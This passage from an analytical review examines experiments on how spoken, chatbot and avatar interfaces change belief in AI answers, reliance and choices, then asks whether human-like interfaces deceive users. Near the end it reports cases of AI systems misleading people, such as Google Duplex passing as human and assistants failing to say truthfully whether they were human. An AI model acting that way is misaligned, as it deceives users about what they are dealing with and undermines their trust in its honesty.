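The voice raised average credibility by just over 0.2 points on the seven-point scale in both experiments (*d* = 0.26 and 0.25). The table shows accurate and false answers separately, with values calculated from the estimates in the experiments' statistical models.

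| Version | Accurate answers | False answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 1, voice | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, text | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Experiment 2, voice | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

Discernment, the gap between belief in accurate answers and belief in false ones, was more than a third lower with the voice in both experiments. The voice raised belief in false answers by 0.33 and 0.30 points. It raised belief in accurate answers by only 0.12 and 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

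The average ratings that Gaiser and Utz give in the text of their paper don't quite match their models, but both show lower discernment for voice than for text. By those averages, discernment was 0.63 for text and 0.31 for voice in the first experiment, and 0.60 and 0.38 in the second. Combining the model estimates from both experiments gives a loss of about 0.20 points with voice, and the data are compatible with a loss anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31.

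Readers did not catch many errors either. Text made people slightly more sceptical of false answers, but readers still rated the credibility of those answers above 5 out of 7 on average.

Part of the loss in discernment could have occurred because ratings near the top of the scale had less room to rise. If the voice had moved every average the same fraction of the way towards 7, discernment would have fallen by about 0.08 points in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. The measured losses were more than twice as large, so the limited room is probably not the only cause. Gaiser and Utz have published their data, and other researchers could check this with the signal detection measure that Higham and colleagues recommend.

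The accurate and false answers concerned different questions, which is a weakness of the design. Some of the gap between them may reflect the topics, since people might doubt any advice about wolves. This affects both readers and listeners, so comparing them is still fair unless the voice happened to suit the three topics with false answers better than the others.

Gaiser and Utz also expected people who cared about a topic to judge the answer more carefully. Instead, people who cared less distinguished more between accurate and false answers. They suggest that interested participants may have skimmed answers they thought they already knew. But participants rated how relevant the information was to their lives after each answer, and someone who realises that advice is false has good reason to call it irrelevant. Spotting the error may therefore have lowered the relevance rating, rather than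 low interest making the error easier to spot.

### When an answer names no source

Voice assistants often leave out where an answer comes from. According to Gaiser and Utz, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos found in *Auditing the information quality of news-related queries on the Alexa voice assistant* (2021) that most of Alexa's answers were of unknown origin. *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, another evaluation of Alexa's news answers, also reports problems with the origin and credibility of its sources. Gaiser and Utz therefore varied the source as well. They credited each answer at random to a reputable website (such as a public authority or public broadcaster), to a less reputable one (such as a lifestyle magazine or a question-and-answer site), or to nobody. These are the average ratings:

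| Version | Reputable source | No source |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text | 5.65 | 5.37 |
| Experiment 1, voice | 5.80 | 5.79 |
| Experiment 2, text | 5.60 | 5.58 |
| Experiment 2, voice | 5.81 | 5.91 |

In both experiments, listeners found an answer without a source at least as credible as one from a reputable website. Readers responded differently only in the first experiment, where they marked down answers without a source about as much as answers from a poor source. In the second, their average ratings hardly changed when the source was missing.

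The statistical tests for the second experiment give conflicting results on whether a missing source affected readers and listeners differently. The overall test was not significant (p = .17), but the matching line in the model's table has a p-value of .006. Gaiser and Utz treat the difference as not replicated, which is the safer interpretation.

Listeners paid attention to sources when they heard them, but did not notice when none was given. In the first experiment, crediting a less reputable website lowered their average rating from 5.80 to 5.40, a slightly larger drop than among readers. An assistant that takes an answer from an unreliable website would therefore seem more credible to listeners if it did not name the source.

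Readers don't always care about sources either. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of written AI answers, one of which was objectively better, and asked which they trusted. They then showed each pair again with extra information, such as the passages that supported each answer. Supporting passages raised trust more than the other additions on factual or technical questions, but people largely ignored them on subjective ones.

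### Static text, a typing chatbot and a voice

Gaiser and Utz compared a smart speaker with a search engine, so their listeners may have missed errors either because they heard the answer or because it seemed to come from someone talking to them. Anderl and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing static text, Alexa's voice and a silent chatbot, which was a recording of the March 2023 version of ChatGPT typing. They tested 556 people in the United Kingdom in June 2023 and 666 in October 2023.

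Half of the answers contained between two and four errors. Some were false facts, and others were contradictions that people could find without knowing the subject. One answer correctly advised making loud noises when meeting a wolf, but said the purpose was to avoid being noticed. For each topic, some participants received an accurate answer and others a false one, so the two could be compared on the same question.

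People found the spoken answers more credible than the static text in both experiments. They were also worse at telling accurate spoken answers from false ones:

| Formats compared | Discernment in Experiment 1 | Discernment in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and static text | Lower with voice (p < .001) | Lower with voice (p = .008) |
| Typing chatbot and static text | No significant difference (p = .212) | Lower with chatbot (p = .029) |
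| Voice and typing chatbot | Lower with voice (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .665) |

Discernment followed the same order in both experiments, even though the chatbot results look contradictory. It was highest with static text, lower with the chatbot, and lowest with the voice. Judging from the p-values, switching from static text to the chatbot accounted for roughly a third of the total drop in discernment between text and voice in the first experiment, and more than four-fifths in the second. The average is a little over half, though the uncertainty is large.

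People read the chatbot's answers, so listening can't explain why they noticed fewer errors in them. The conversational form may itself make errors harder to notice. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people question the answers less because they assume, as they do in human conversation, that a speaker is normally trying to tell the truth. If so, a voice assistant makes errors harder to notice in two ways, because people have to listen to it and because it seems to be talking to them. Only the second applies to a text chatbot.

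A less social explanation is that people can read static text at their own speed, while those who watched the recording had to follow words as they appeared. This may have made it harder to compare sentences. An experiment could test this by revealing an encyclopedia article word by word, or by showing a chatbot's complete answer at once. Huschens and colleagues showed complete answers in a ChatGPT layout but did not test wrong ones.

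Removing brand names in the second experiment made no detectable difference to credibility or discernment, so brand names do not explain the results. Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but they gave lower ratings to the answers that seemed to come from an encyclopedia. This may be because people expect more of an encyclopedia and react more strongly when it is wrong.

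Anderl and colleagues dropped two topics after the first experiment. People had found the answer about wolves less credible than the others, whether or not it was accurate. People who used the voice or the chatbot had rated the false answer about the number of bones in the body slightly higher than the true one. Removing the bones question should, if anything, have helped people tell true answers from false ones in these two formats, but they were still worse at it with both. People were also much worse at this overall in the second experiment, so the results depend heavily on which questions and errors the researchers choose.

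Both teams belonged to the same research institute in Tübingen, and they reused some questions, including those about bones and wolves. Four experiments with about 2,000 people make the basic finding on voice fairly solid, but replications by other groups using different questions would make it more convincing.

### Why people might miss the errors

Anderl and colleagues looked for reasons by measuring processing fluency, social presence, enjoyment and mental effort. Each cell gives the average for the first experiment and then the second.

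| Measure | Voice | Typing chatbot | Static text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency (1 to 7) | 5.61, 5.45 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.97, 5.90 |
| Social presence (1 to 7) | 3.41, 3.26 | 3.72, 3.53 | 2.49, 2.56 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.60, 4.32 | 4.96, 4.99 | 5.24, 4.53 |
| Mental effort (0 to 100) | 86.9, 77.5 | 85.1, 75.2 | 85.9, 72.8 |

The voice was harder to follow than either kind of text. Both conversational formats produced more social presence than static text, and the typing chatbot produced at least as much as the voice, so people evidently don't need to hear a system to feel they are dealing with someone.

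Anderl and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much the format affected credibility through social presence, fluency and enjoyment. Each estimate combines how much the format changes the measure with how closely the measure is related to credibility. People who reported more social presence, fluency or enjoyment also found the information more credible. The conversational formats therefore gained credibility through social presence and lost some through lower fluency, as the account of opposing effects predicts. In the first experiment, they also lost some through lower enjoyment.

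These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so the analysis left most of the credibility advantage of the conversational formats unexplained. It is even less clear why people believed the voice at least as much as the chatbot, since the voice was harder to follow, less enjoyable and produced no more social presence. Missed errors could explain this, because listeners who don't notice a mistake won't lower their rating for it. None of the four measures captures whether people noticed errors.

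The analysis also examined average credibility, so it cannot show why discernment fell. The links it found are only correlations. Anderl and colleagues suggest testing the causes directly, for example by using a hard-to-read font or making a voice sound more mechanical.

Their results don't support the idea that listeners make less effort, since people reported putting about as much mental effort into the voice as into the text. Listeners may have used that effort just to follow the words, leaving less for checking them, but a question about total effort can't show how it was divided.

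Experiments with recordings suggest that ease of listening affects belief. Lab Manager's *What Makes Someone Believe or Reject Science?* reports 2018 work by Eryn Newman of the Australian National University, who found that people believed scientists less when the recording had poor sound quality. If that applies to assistants, today's clearer voices should lose less credibility from being hard to listen to than the Alexa voice did. Listeners would then believe correct answers more, but they still couldn't look back at a wrong one.

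### Does the voice have to sound human?

If social presence hides errors, a lifelike voice should hide more of them than a flat, mechanical one. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, came close to testing this with 81 people and a simulated AI symptom checker. In each of eight cases, participants read about a patient, chose one of three diagnoses, heard a recommendation with no text on the screen, and could then change their diagnosis. The recommendation agreed with their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

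The human-like voice came from ElevenLabs' speech software and included breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", the German "um". The machine-like voice came from Microsoft, and the researchers lowered its pitch and slowed it slightly. Participants heard a marked difference between the two.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed, and neither figure depended significantly on how mechanical the AI's voice sounded. Their confidence and decision time followed the same pattern. Making a voice sound more mechanical may therefore do little to make listeners more cautious.

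The experiment is a limited test of error detection. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so some of the changes may have been improvements and others mistakes. They also had no written version for comparison. The hesitations may have made the human-like voice sound unsure, which could have cancelled out any advantage from its warmth.

Other features of a voice might matter more. *The Influence of Voice Similarity on Cognitive Processes*, a dissertation from the University of Tübingen, reports that people more often judged false trivia statements to be true when they heard them twice and the voice resembled their own. The effect was subtle, but it is a reason to be cautious about assistants that adapt their voice to each user.

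### False stories as text, sound and video

Neither Gaiser and Utz nor Anderl and colleagues tested video. Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) did, in *Seeing Is Believing*, using false news on WhatsApp. They gave each of 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna one false story as text, sound or video. The stories were about rice made from plastic, a travelling salesman whom villagers took for a terrorist, and a politician who appeared drunk because someone had slowed the recording.

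People rated the stories as more credible on video (an average of 4.58 out of 7) than as audio (3.94) or text (3.87). The negligible gap between audio and text seems to conflict with the finding that a voice increases belief in false answers. But with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that Gaiser and Utz found.

When the researchers asked directly whether the story was real, 58 per cent said yes after the video, 48 per cent after the sound and 33 per cent after the text. By this measure, sound seems to have made people more gullible than text did, although a gap of 15 percentage points between groups this small could be chance.

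People with little interest in the subject believed the story more when it was a video. They found the video more realistic, which statistically explained the difference. People with a strong interest found the story more credible as text or sound. However, as in Gaiser and Utz's experiments, participants rated their interest after seeing the story, so believing it may have made it seem more important.

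These results apply only loosely to a talking avatar, because the videos seemed to show the events themselves. One participant believed the rice story because "I saw the plastic rice being made in front of me". All the stories were false, so the experiment also can't show whether video would have raised belief in true stories just as much, leaving discernment unchanged.

### From recordings to real conversations

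In all these comparisons of text, sound and video, participants only read, watched or listened. Anderl and colleagues think the conversational form would have a stronger effect in a real exchange, because people would feel more social presence when the system responded to them. Gaiser and Utz add that people often do other things while using a smart speaker, which leaves less attention for checking the answer.

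In real conversations, people can also catch mistakes by asking follow-up questions or looking things up. Anderl and colleagues excluded the roughly 7 per cent of participants who admitted checking facts online, although these are the people most likely to discover an error. The number of people who checked did not differ significantly between formats, but a modest difference would have been hard to detect with only 44 checkers in the first experiment and 50 in the second.

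The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to find. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) describes similar experiments with written answers, in which the researchers deliberately planted isolated, easy-to-detect errors. They acknowledge that errors in real conversations are probably much harder to spot. If hardly anyone notices an error in writing, hearing it instead can't make detection much worse. Text should therefore have the greatest advantage for errors that people can find by rereading, such as contradictions.

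People may try harder when a mistake has consequences for them. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they were right only about a third as often as people who had no AI. With a reward, they asked for advice less, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers. The experiments did not compare text with voice, but the results suggest that listeners with a real nosebleed might be more careful than participants who are only rating a series of answers.

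Knowing that a voice is AI-generated may not make listeners more careful. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people, some of whom knew that AI had made it. Those who knew felt less need to check its facts than the others did. The experiment was small and did not include a written version.

Gaiser's dissertation, defended in March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about everyday use of smart speakers. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from the Tübingen institute IWM, users value the convenience of these devices but rarely question their answers. They also find the same information more credible when they hear it, even if the device names no source. The dissertation comes from the same line of research as the 2024 paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

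How much harm this does depends on how often a voice assistant is wrong, and on which subjects. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked voice assistants to produce radio segments containing false claims. The assistants repeated false claims about health less often than those about politics. ChatGPT Voice refused all five health claims, and Gemini Live repeated one. But an assistant that refuses deliberate requests for false content can still give a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

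Some people can't look at a screen to check what they hear. *Say It My Way*, a study of blind people using an AI system that answers questions about images, found that participants checked its readings of printed text less often than its descriptions of scenes. One participant assumed that "the app would not invent information". But for medication labels, test dates and medical reports, participants preferred to ask a sighted person or compare answers from several AI tools.

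## Whether ratings of credibility predict what people do

Nearly all the results so far are ratings of credibility. But wrong advice to tilt your head back during a nosebleed causes harm when someone follows it, and researchers who only ask how credible the advice was have to assume that people act on what they believe.

Ratings of credibility may not predict what people do. A spoken suggestion could draw attention to one option, make people feel they should decide quickly, or make them reluctant to disappoint the speaker. Any of these could change what people do without changing how much they believe the speaker. Belief can also rise without any effect on action. In Parmar and colleagues' experiment, ready-made gestures made a health counsellor's information more credible, but the counsellor persuaded people more when she stood still.

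In the first experiment by Flavián and colleagues, people who found a recommendation more credible were much more willing to follow it, with a correlation of 0.82. But hearing the recommendation instead of reading it made almost no difference to how willing they were, so the correlation doesn't show that a more credible interface gets more people to act. The second experiment recorded people's choices, but Flavián and colleagues did not report how credible people found the recommendation.

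A better test compares interfaces and measures both credibility and choices in the same people.

### Talking to an avatar before shopping

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran such a test in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigning 576 people in the United States to six groups of 94 to 100. Four groups had a spoken conversation about sustainable shopping, each with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an ordinary, unnamed woman (the generic avatar). A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and a control group had no conversation.

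The most useful comparison is between the generic avatar and the chatbot. Both played an unnamed person with no special expertise, followed parallel instructions and had the same facts about packaging. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies. The avatar used ElevenLabs' voice software and appeared as a still, slightly cartoonish picture. Each conversation had to last at least five minutes.

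Participants did a simulated shopping task before and after it. In each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit), they chose between two products at the same price, one of which had less packaging. Their score was the number of times they chose the one with less packaging, from 0 to 4.

After the conversation, people who had talked to the generic avatar made on average 0.398 more sustainable choices than those who had typed to the chatbot, once the researchers had adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics. This means they chose the product with less packaging about ten percentage points more often. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.67, and the q-value, a p-value corrected for multiple comparisons, was .007. The chatbot's users did no better than people who had no conversation; the difference was only 0.002 choices.

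Credibility ratings did not follow the same pattern:

| Version | Credibility of the agent (1 to 7) | Extra sustainable choices compared with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 5.32 | 0.51 |
| Emma Watson | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Greta Thunberg | 4.74 | 0.60 |
| Generic avatar | 4.69 | 0.40 |
| Text chatbot | 4.69 | – |

The generic avatar changed people's choices although they found it exactly as credible, on average, as the chatbot. The Thunberg avatar had the largest estimated effect on choices and was barely more credible than either. (The four avatars' effects on choices did not differ significantly from one another.)

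Equal averages could hide a small real difference in credibility. Like Anderl and colleagues, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on choices credibility could explain. For the generic avatar, the estimate was 0.003 choices, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.065. Even at the top of that range, credibility would account for only about a sixth of the avatar's advantage. For the whale, it accounted for about a quarter. These estimates are correlational, and participants rated the agent after making their choices.

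The credibility questionnaire measured source credibility (the agent's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise), not how far participants believed the facts about packaging. Participants may have believed these facts more when they heard them, as the listeners in Gaiser and Utz's experiments did, without thinking more highly of the speaker. The closest measure of belief is a questionnaire on environmental attitudes, where the generic avatar's small advantage over the chatbot could easily be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that an interface can change choices without making the agent seem more credible, but weaker evidence that it can do so without changing what people believe.

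### How far the shopping result goes

The effect did not extend to other kinds of action. Participants said what share of a study bonus they would donate to a climate cause, and none of the five conversations changed this by more than about two percentage points compared with the control group. Willingness to share climate information differed by less than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. None of these differences was significant.

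One explanation is that a donation would have reduced the participant's payment, while choosing the soap with less packaging cost nothing, because the prices were equal and nobody bought anything. Another is that the shopping task came straight after a conversation about packaging. The control group improved by 0.57 choices just from doing the task twice, so people may have worked out what the researchers were looking for. This can't by itself explain why the avatars did better than the chatbot, but people who had just spoken with an avatar about packaging may have felt more obliged to give the expected answer. Work on politeness towards computers makes that plausible.

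The avatar also differed from the chatbot in three ways at once. It had a picture and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing. Saying aloud that refillable bottles are a good idea might influence someone more than hearing a machine say it, so the effect might come from the user's voice rather than the avatar's. Adding one group that typed and heard spoken replies and another that spoke and read written replies would help to separate these possibilities.

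The same laboratory's earlier *Future You* experiment found no such advantage for an avatar, but it was much smaller and measured feelings, so the two results are compatible.

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants (49.8 per cent) returned and did a similar shopping task. The generic avatar's group now made 0.26 more sustainable choices than the control group, but the confidence interval runs from −0.24 to 0.76, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted. Only the whale's group still made clearly more sustainable choices than the control group, with a difference of 0.66, and the whale did not clearly outperform the other avatars. Some people had had a second conversation in the meantime, so the follow-up doesn't isolate the lasting effect of the first. Those who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who didn't. Losing half the sample weakens the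 follow-up results but not the immediate ones, which come from all 576 people.

### Following spoken recommendations

Experiments on product recommendations suggest that speech could affect choices without affecting belief. In *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav report five online experiments with 6,103 adults. People followed recommendations more often when they heard them than when they read them, whether the voice was human or automated.

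A conference poster from the same project, *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, describes some earlier experiments. In one, 724 people chose among three products in several categories after hearing a recommendation or reading it in type or handwriting. They followed the spoken recommendations more than the handwritten ones, even though they thought the handwritten ones came from a more human source. This counts against the idea that a voice works by making the recommender seem human. In another, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to play the one they picked. An automated voice again influenced them more than writing, so the effect also occurs when a choice has a small real consequence.

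The experiment most relevant to belief used news instead of products. Mariadassou and colleagues presented 592 people with headlines about bad events in various places, either as speech or as text, and asked how appealing each place was to visit and how far they believed the headline. Places were less appealing when people heard the bad news than when they read it (p = .029), but belief in the headlines did not differ significantly.

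The headlines seemed to have more influence when spoken, without being more believable. But the difference in appeal was only just significant, and the study could have missed a modest increase in belief like the one Gaiser and Utz found. Appeal was also measured by a rating, and people might still have gone to the places described.

Mariadassou and colleagues think speech creates urgency because spoken words disappear at once and people want to decide while they still remember them. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school, describes their test of this idea, which used written recommendations in which each word vanished shortly after it appeared. People followed these as often as they followed spoken ones. If disappearing text can have the same effect as speech, neither a voice nor a human-like speaker is necessary for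 it.

*Not-so Easy Listening*, a report of fifteen experiments on shopping by voice, offers a different explanation. Listeners found it harder than readers did to compare options, because they had to hold the options in memory. They chose the recommended item more often, perhaps because that was easiest, but they also put off the decision more often.

Text that disappears is also hard to compare, so the test Reese describes fits both explanations. But someone who feels urgency should decide sooner, while someone who can't compare the options may prefer to wait. The extra delays in the fifteen experiments therefore support the comparison explanation, at least when people hear several options in a row. Urgency may matter more for a single short recommendation. Under either explanation, people can take a voice assistant's suggestion without finding it more credible.

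The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. According to Reese, the effect in the study was small but consistent, and the messages were short and simple. Participants also chose almost immediately, and Levav expects a recommendation to have less influence once it is no longer fresh in people's minds. This would limit its effect on a decision about surgery more than on a choice of beer.

### Relying on a housing adviser

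When advice can be wrong, it matters whether people check it before acting. Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, using a system that helped people find student housing in the Dutch city of Delft. Half of the participants gave their requirements to a text chatbot, and the other half entered them in a web form. The chatbot ran on Google's Dialogflow, a tool for building scripted conversations, which was released before current language models.

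Each search had exactly one correct house. An accurate version of the system recommended it if the user had entered the requirements correctly, while an inaccurate version always recommended a wrong one. Participants could accept the recommendation or search the full list of houses themselves. Gupta and colleagues recruited 240 people and analysed 456 searches by 228 of them.

| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Searches in which people opened the full list | Searches that ended with the correct house |
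|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, accurate | 3.87 | 38% | 65% |
| Web form, accurate | 2.35 | 72% | 63% |
| Chatbot, inaccurate | 3.45 | 65% | 42% |
| Web form, inaccurate | 2.37 | 86% | 53% |

Here people's ratings matched their behaviour. They trusted the chatbot more than the form and checked its recommendations less. When the system was accurate, this did them no harm, and they finished about a minute sooner than people who used the form. When it was inaccurate, they chose the correct house less often.

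Chatbot users seem to have succeeded less often only because fewer of them opened the list. The inaccurate system never recommended the correct house, so people could find it only by opening the list. When they did, about 65 per cent of searches succeeded with the chatbot and 62 per cent with the form.

The difference in checking is too large to attribute to chance. The difference in correct answers is less certain. Its p-value is roughly .1 even if each search is treated as independent, although most people did two searches.

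These results measure how much people checked, whereas Cohn and colleagues measured their intention to check elsewhere, which a voice did not significantly change. Observing people is more reliable because they may not know in advance how much they will check. Gupta and colleagues also compared two text interfaces, so their experiment did not test the effect of a voice.

It is less clear that trust caused the difference in checking. The trust score averaged answers to 26 questions about the system's quality, including how easy it was to use and how adequate its interface was. People who used the web form gave it almost the same score whether its recommendations were right or wrong, which suggests that the score largely reflected the form itself. A clumsy form could both lower the score and make people check the list because they doubted that they had filled in the form correctly. The chatbot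 might then have reduced checking because it was easier to use rather than more credible.

The chatbot's users trusted the accurate version more than the inaccurate one, and opened the list far more often when using the inaccurate one. By that standard they were more discerning than people who used the form, whose trust did not change. But they still checked too little, because they started from a much higher level of trust. An interface can therefore make people's ratings more discerning and still leave more of them with a wrong answer.

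### Clicking through to sources

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tested whether a chatbot's personality affects how often people check its answers by opening the sources it links to. In July 2025, 57 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom read a conversation about coffee and heart health. The researchers had generated it with an OpenAI model and then edited it.

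Participants pressed a button to send each of three prepared questions and watched the replies appear. A friendly version of the assistant used emojis and jokes, and a scientific version used statistics and technical terms. For example, the friendly one called filtered coffee "tastier too", while the scientific one called it "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries. One of the three replies contained a factual error. Every reply had two links to pages with correct information.

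Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) opened none of the links, although they knew they would earn a small bonus for each correct answer in a quiz afterwards. Some said the links reassured them anyway. One was satisfied because the assistant "pasted source links, however, I did not double check it".

The assistant's personality had no significant effect on how many different links people opened. Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly assistant (p = .007), and they see this as a promising way to encourage checking, but the evidence is fragile. Most people loaded no pages while four loaded pages more than 20 times each, and the statistical model assumes far less variation than that. It also estimates 18 quantities from only 57 people. Its main estimate for personality, −71 on a logarithmic scale, would mean that the scientific style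 cut page loads by a factor with more than 30 digits. Such an extreme figure suggests that the model's estimates are unreliable, so its p-value provides little evidence on whether a friendly style helps.

The quiz had three true-or-false questions, and Degachi and colleagues measured reliance as the share of answers that agreed with the assistant. Trust, reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two personalities. People's stated trust in the assistant was also not significantly correlated with their reliance on it.

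The experiment is only weak evidence that credibility ratings and reliance are unrelated. With 57 people, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.36, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Three questions are also a crude measure of reliance, because whether a person's answer matched the assistant's was sometimes an accident. One participant accepted the assistant's wrong figure for a safe amount of caffeine but still reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Another read a correct reply and drew the wrong conclusion from it. A longer quiz would average out more of these accidents.

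### Enjoyment and security risks

People can also rely on a voice assistant in ways unrelated to its answers, such as keeping its microphone on at home. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026) describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Once the researchers accounted for enjoyment, they found no direct link between human-likeness and perceived risk.

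The study's design doesn't support the article's claim that this is cause and effect. The researchers surveyed people about assistants they already used, rather than randomly assigning them more or less human-like ones. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, in which researchers propose a chain of causes and estimate the strength of each link. A good fit means that the data are compatible with the proposed chain, but a different chain may fit just as well. People who worry little about security may enjoy their assistant more as a result, and then describe it in warmer, more human terms. The most worried people may never have bought an assistant, or may have stopped using it before the survey.

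Voorveld and Araujo found that people worried most about security with a smart speaker. The survey is compatible with that finding, because a voice may worry people more than text does, even if a pleasant voice worries them less than a flat one.

Perceived risk is also a rating. To test whether a pleasant voice makes people less careful, researchers could randomly assign them an assistant with a lifelike or a mechanical voice, have it ask for a home address or card number, and count how many people refuse.

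## Whether a human-like interface deceives its users

A voice or a face can change what people believe without changing the answer they get. Some critics conclude that companies deceive people by making assistants human-like. The American consumer group behind Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, for example, blames businesses' design choices for chatbots that can "pose as people". When the argument is about the credibility of answers, it has three premises and a conclusion:

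1. A human-like interface makes people believe an assistant's answers more, without making the answers more accurate.
2. The company that designs the interface can foresee this.
3. Causing people to believe something more firmly than the evidence warrants misleads them, even if every sentence they hear is true.
4. Giving an assistant such an interface is therefore deceptive, or at least dishonest.

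Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. Dishonesty is broader, and can include not caring whether one misleads people. Suppose a salesman with no medical training wears a white coat to sell vitamins. Everything he says about the vitamins may be true, but the coat leads customers to trust him more than they should. According to the argument, a lifelike voice can have the same effect on users of a conversational AI.

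### Testing the premises

Only some human-like interfaces make people more likely to believe an AI. Alexa's voice made false answers more credible in Gaiser and Utz's experiments, but Haresamudram and colleagues found no significant effect of voice or body on trust, and Sun and colleagues' talking robot did worse than text. Wording can have an effect too. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Chiesurin and others in which very natural-sounding replies led people to trust the replies' accuracy without justification. Anyone who accuses a company of misleading people with a human-like interface therefore needs evidence about that company's product.

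Companies know that they are making their assistants more human-like. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a June 2025 upgrade that made ChatGPT's voice "more fluid and human-like", with realistic pauses and better expression of empathy and sarcasm. OpenAI may only have wanted to make conversations pleasant, so this doesn't show that it expected people to believe the answers more. The same notes mention ongoing experiments on how long models should think before they answer. A company that can run those could also test whether the voice affects belief, by giving users wrong answers in two different voices in a controlled study and comparing how many people believe them.

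The premise about misleading people is harder to assess, because people can become more confident without becoming overconfident. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and readers are on average 75 per cent confident in its answers. A voice that raises their confidence to 80 per cent brings it closer to the assistant's accuracy. If the assistant is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same voice increases their overconfidence from 15 percentage points to 20. A voice could therefore stop misleading people on average if the company improves the model behind it.

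However, nobody benefits from believing wrong advice about a nosebleed more firmly, even if the assistant is usually accurate. The accusation of deception is therefore stronger if the interface makes users worse at telling right advice from wrong than if it makes them believe advice more on average.

The premise is also too broad. Clear printing and a newsreader's calm delivery probably make people believe information more, and few would call them deceptive. The salesman's white coat is different because it falsely suggests that he has medical training. To show that a voice is deceptive, critics need to say what false thing it suggests.

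If a human-like interface suggests something false, it is most plausibly that someone understands the advice and takes responsibility for it. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that a system without agency can't be responsible for what it produces. If listeners believe a voice because they assume, as they would with a person, that the speaker is trying to tell the truth, the interface gains credibility from an assumption that may not apply. But if they believe it only because a clear voice is easy to follow, "deceptive" is the wrong word, because the interface has suggested nothing false. Anderl and colleagues could not explain most of the extra credibility they found, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

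### Three false beliefs

A human-like interface could encourage users to believe that the system is a person, that it has feelings or experiences, or that its answers are more reliable than they are. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, people who know that a smart speaker is a machine may still think it cares about them, or may follow its wrong advice even though they are sure it feels nothing.

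Google's Duplex, a 2018 system that made phone calls, led people to believe they were talking to a human, partly because it hesitated as people do. Abercrombie and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Gros and others, in which research systems and commercial voice assistants mostly failed to answer truthfully when asked whether they were human. Those systems are now old, but the risk of confusion has grown. Kara, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, notes that language models can now simulate human conversation convincingly when nothing on the screen reminds users they are talking to a machine.

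An assistant can encourage the belief that it has feelings even while denying that it has any. In an example from *Mirages*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, a user asks a system whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The system replies that it has no body or emotions, but it calls itself "I" and adds that it understands that many people enjoy the sensation. They suggest a reply that uses "generative language models" instead of "I" and attributes the remark about people's enjoyment to the model's data. They also cite research from 2023 in which children were unsure whether voice assistants had feelings.

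Some beliefs that a human-like interface encourages may not be false. A chatbot without a body is wrong if it claims to have felt the sun, but whether a language model could have any experience is disputed. Abercrombie and colleagues say that dialogue systems cannot experience empathy, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the wider question as open. If it is open, an assistant that confidently claims or denies having feelings goes beyond the evidence.

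Research on politeness to computers suggests that people may also respond to a machine socially without believing anything false about it. Someone who thanks a smart speaker needn't think it appreciates the thanks. An interface that produces only such reactions does not, strictly speaking, deceive anyone, although a company could still exploit those reactions.

Overestimating an answer's reliability matters most of the three for credibility, and users can do it without mistaking a machine for a person. Gaiser and Utz told their participants that the answers came from a search engine or a smart speaker, and the voice still made false answers more credible. The statement "I am an AI" directly corrects only the belief that the system is a person. It gives no information about whether the AI has feelings or how often it is wrong.

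The statement might affect those other beliefs indirectly, in ways that are hard to predict. Kara points out that people's social instincts "don't switch off" when they know they are dealing with a machine. Someone who considers AI unreliable may become more careful after a disclosure, while someone who thinks machines are objective may become less careful. In Hebbel-Seeger's small experiment, people who knew that AI had made a podcast felt less need to check its facts.

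### Objections and replies

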